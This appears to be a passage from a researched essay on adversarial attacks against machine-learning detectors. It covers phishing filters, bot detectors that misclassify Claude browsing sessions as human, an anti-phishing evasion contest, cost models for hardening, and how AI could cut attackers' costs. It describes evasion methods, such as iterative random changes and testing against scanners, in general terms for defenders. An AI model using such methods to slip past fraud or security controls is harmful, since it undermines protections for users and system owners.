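Microsoft's filters flagged most of these messages, using several layers of protection that didn't depend on the hidden characters alone. "Most" is too vague to serve as a detection rate, but the result suggests that a change that confuses one component may have little effect on the whole filter.

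AI can also operate a browser, which matters for fraud controls meant to tell people from bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude carried out ordinary web tasks. Three detectors trained to separate humans from bots classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human, while a fourth flagged them all. When the researchers added "AI agent" as a third class, their detectors detected every session, even when the agents replayed real people's mouse movements.

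The agents in the first test got through without trying to evade detection, because the training data contained nothing like them. Most of the uncertain phishing pages had the same problem. The perfect result after retraining probably wouldn't hold on real websites. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read pages, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The detectors also relied on mouse signals that the browser-control software failed to produce, and a fraudster could use different software.

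### Are researchers studying the wrong attacks?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that much research on attacks misses the real threat. They examined 88 papers on machine learning security from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a real system. The papers usually measured the queries or computing time an attack needed, and none counted the attacker's own labour.

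In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. After each query, they saw the estimated probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two experts, last submission on day 42 |
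| 2nd | 343 | Method not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human effort |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries. It may have taken more working time than most, although the winners spent part of the 42 days waiting to see how others did. A criminal who can send thousands of queries would probably prefer the fourth team's approach, but one attacking a system like Facebook's, which blocks rapid automated queries, might need the winners' expertise.

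Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in 2022. He said that the main effort in such an attack goes into building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, rather than into the optimisation. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many common attacks already get past detection.

Raff and colleagues turn that question into a calculation. Suppose a model is right on a share A of ordinary items, and a share p of all items are attacks designed to fool it. They assume that every such attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while a hardened model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other items wrong. If all errors cost the same, hardening is worthwhile only when it reduces accuracy by less than

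z = p × A,

even before counting the cost of training. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of items, the owner can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points.

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions allow a loss of up to 8.7 points. If attacks also make up only 1 in 10,000 items, the limit falls to about 0.1 points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should first use cheaper protections, such as restricting who can use a model, but they make an exception for banks because the rewards for attackers are so high.

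This reading still matches what people have observed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It also reports the argument that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without querying the model or knowing anything about it.

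The opposing reading is that attackers use simple methods only while these work well enough. Raff and colleagues partly accept this. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in if a company improves its ordinary security and its models but does nothing about such attacks.

Attackers can optimise without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and builds on whichever works best. Malware developers who test early versions on public scanners already do something similar, as do card fraudsters who switch cards or devices after a rejection. Both groups are searching for a way past the classifier, though with far less mathematics than Lowd and Meek's attacker.

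AI makes this reading more plausible because it reduces the labour that Berlin considered expensive. Language models can write the tool, produce varied messages and interpret failed attempts. Whether this changes criminals' methods depends on how much they can earn from the alternatives. In the invented example below, a phishing campaign earns $10,000 if it gets through. Simple disguises cost $50 and succeed 20% of the time, while an optimised attack costs $5,000 and succeeds 60% of the time.

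| Situation | Expected profit, simple | Expected profit, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $1,950 | $1,000 |
| The filter's owner cuts the success of simple disguises to 5% | $450 | $1,000 |
| Instead, AI cuts the cost of optimisation to $500 | $1,950 | $5,500 |
| AI cuts the cost, but other layers limit the optimised attack to 22% | $1,950 | $1,700 |

Criminals may switch from simple tricks to optimised attacks if optimisation becomes easier or the simple tricks stop working. They may have no reason to switch if the rest of the system stops most optimised attacks.

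### Evidence that could decide between them

The best test would use a random sample of everything a system accepted, including the items it was confident about. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits for any deployed model, with people carefully labelling the sample. If an audit of 3,000 accepted items found no optimised attacks, such attacks would probably make up less than 0.1% of everything the system accepted. If audits kept finding none as AI tools became cheaper and more common, that would favour the view that researchers have concentrated on the wrong attacks.

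The auditors would need a way to recognise an optimised attack, and could try running each disguised item through an unrelated detector. A missing logo should hinder many image-based detectors, while a change calculated for one model should often work less well on others. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because some optimised attacks transfer between models.

A long series of nearly identical items with steadily falling scores in the owner's logs would support the other reading, because it would suggest an automated search. Criminal software that included a substitute model would be stronger evidence. It would also be evidence if phishers searched systematically when a simple trick stopped working, rather than trying another trick or moving to a less protected target.

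Owners should also measure how long each new disguise takes to appear after they update a filter, because AI could do damage just by helping attackers find simple tricks sooner. If AI cuts the time attackers need from 7 days to 1, then by the earlier formula for retraining, an owner who takes 15 days to respond is exposed 94% of the time instead of 68%.
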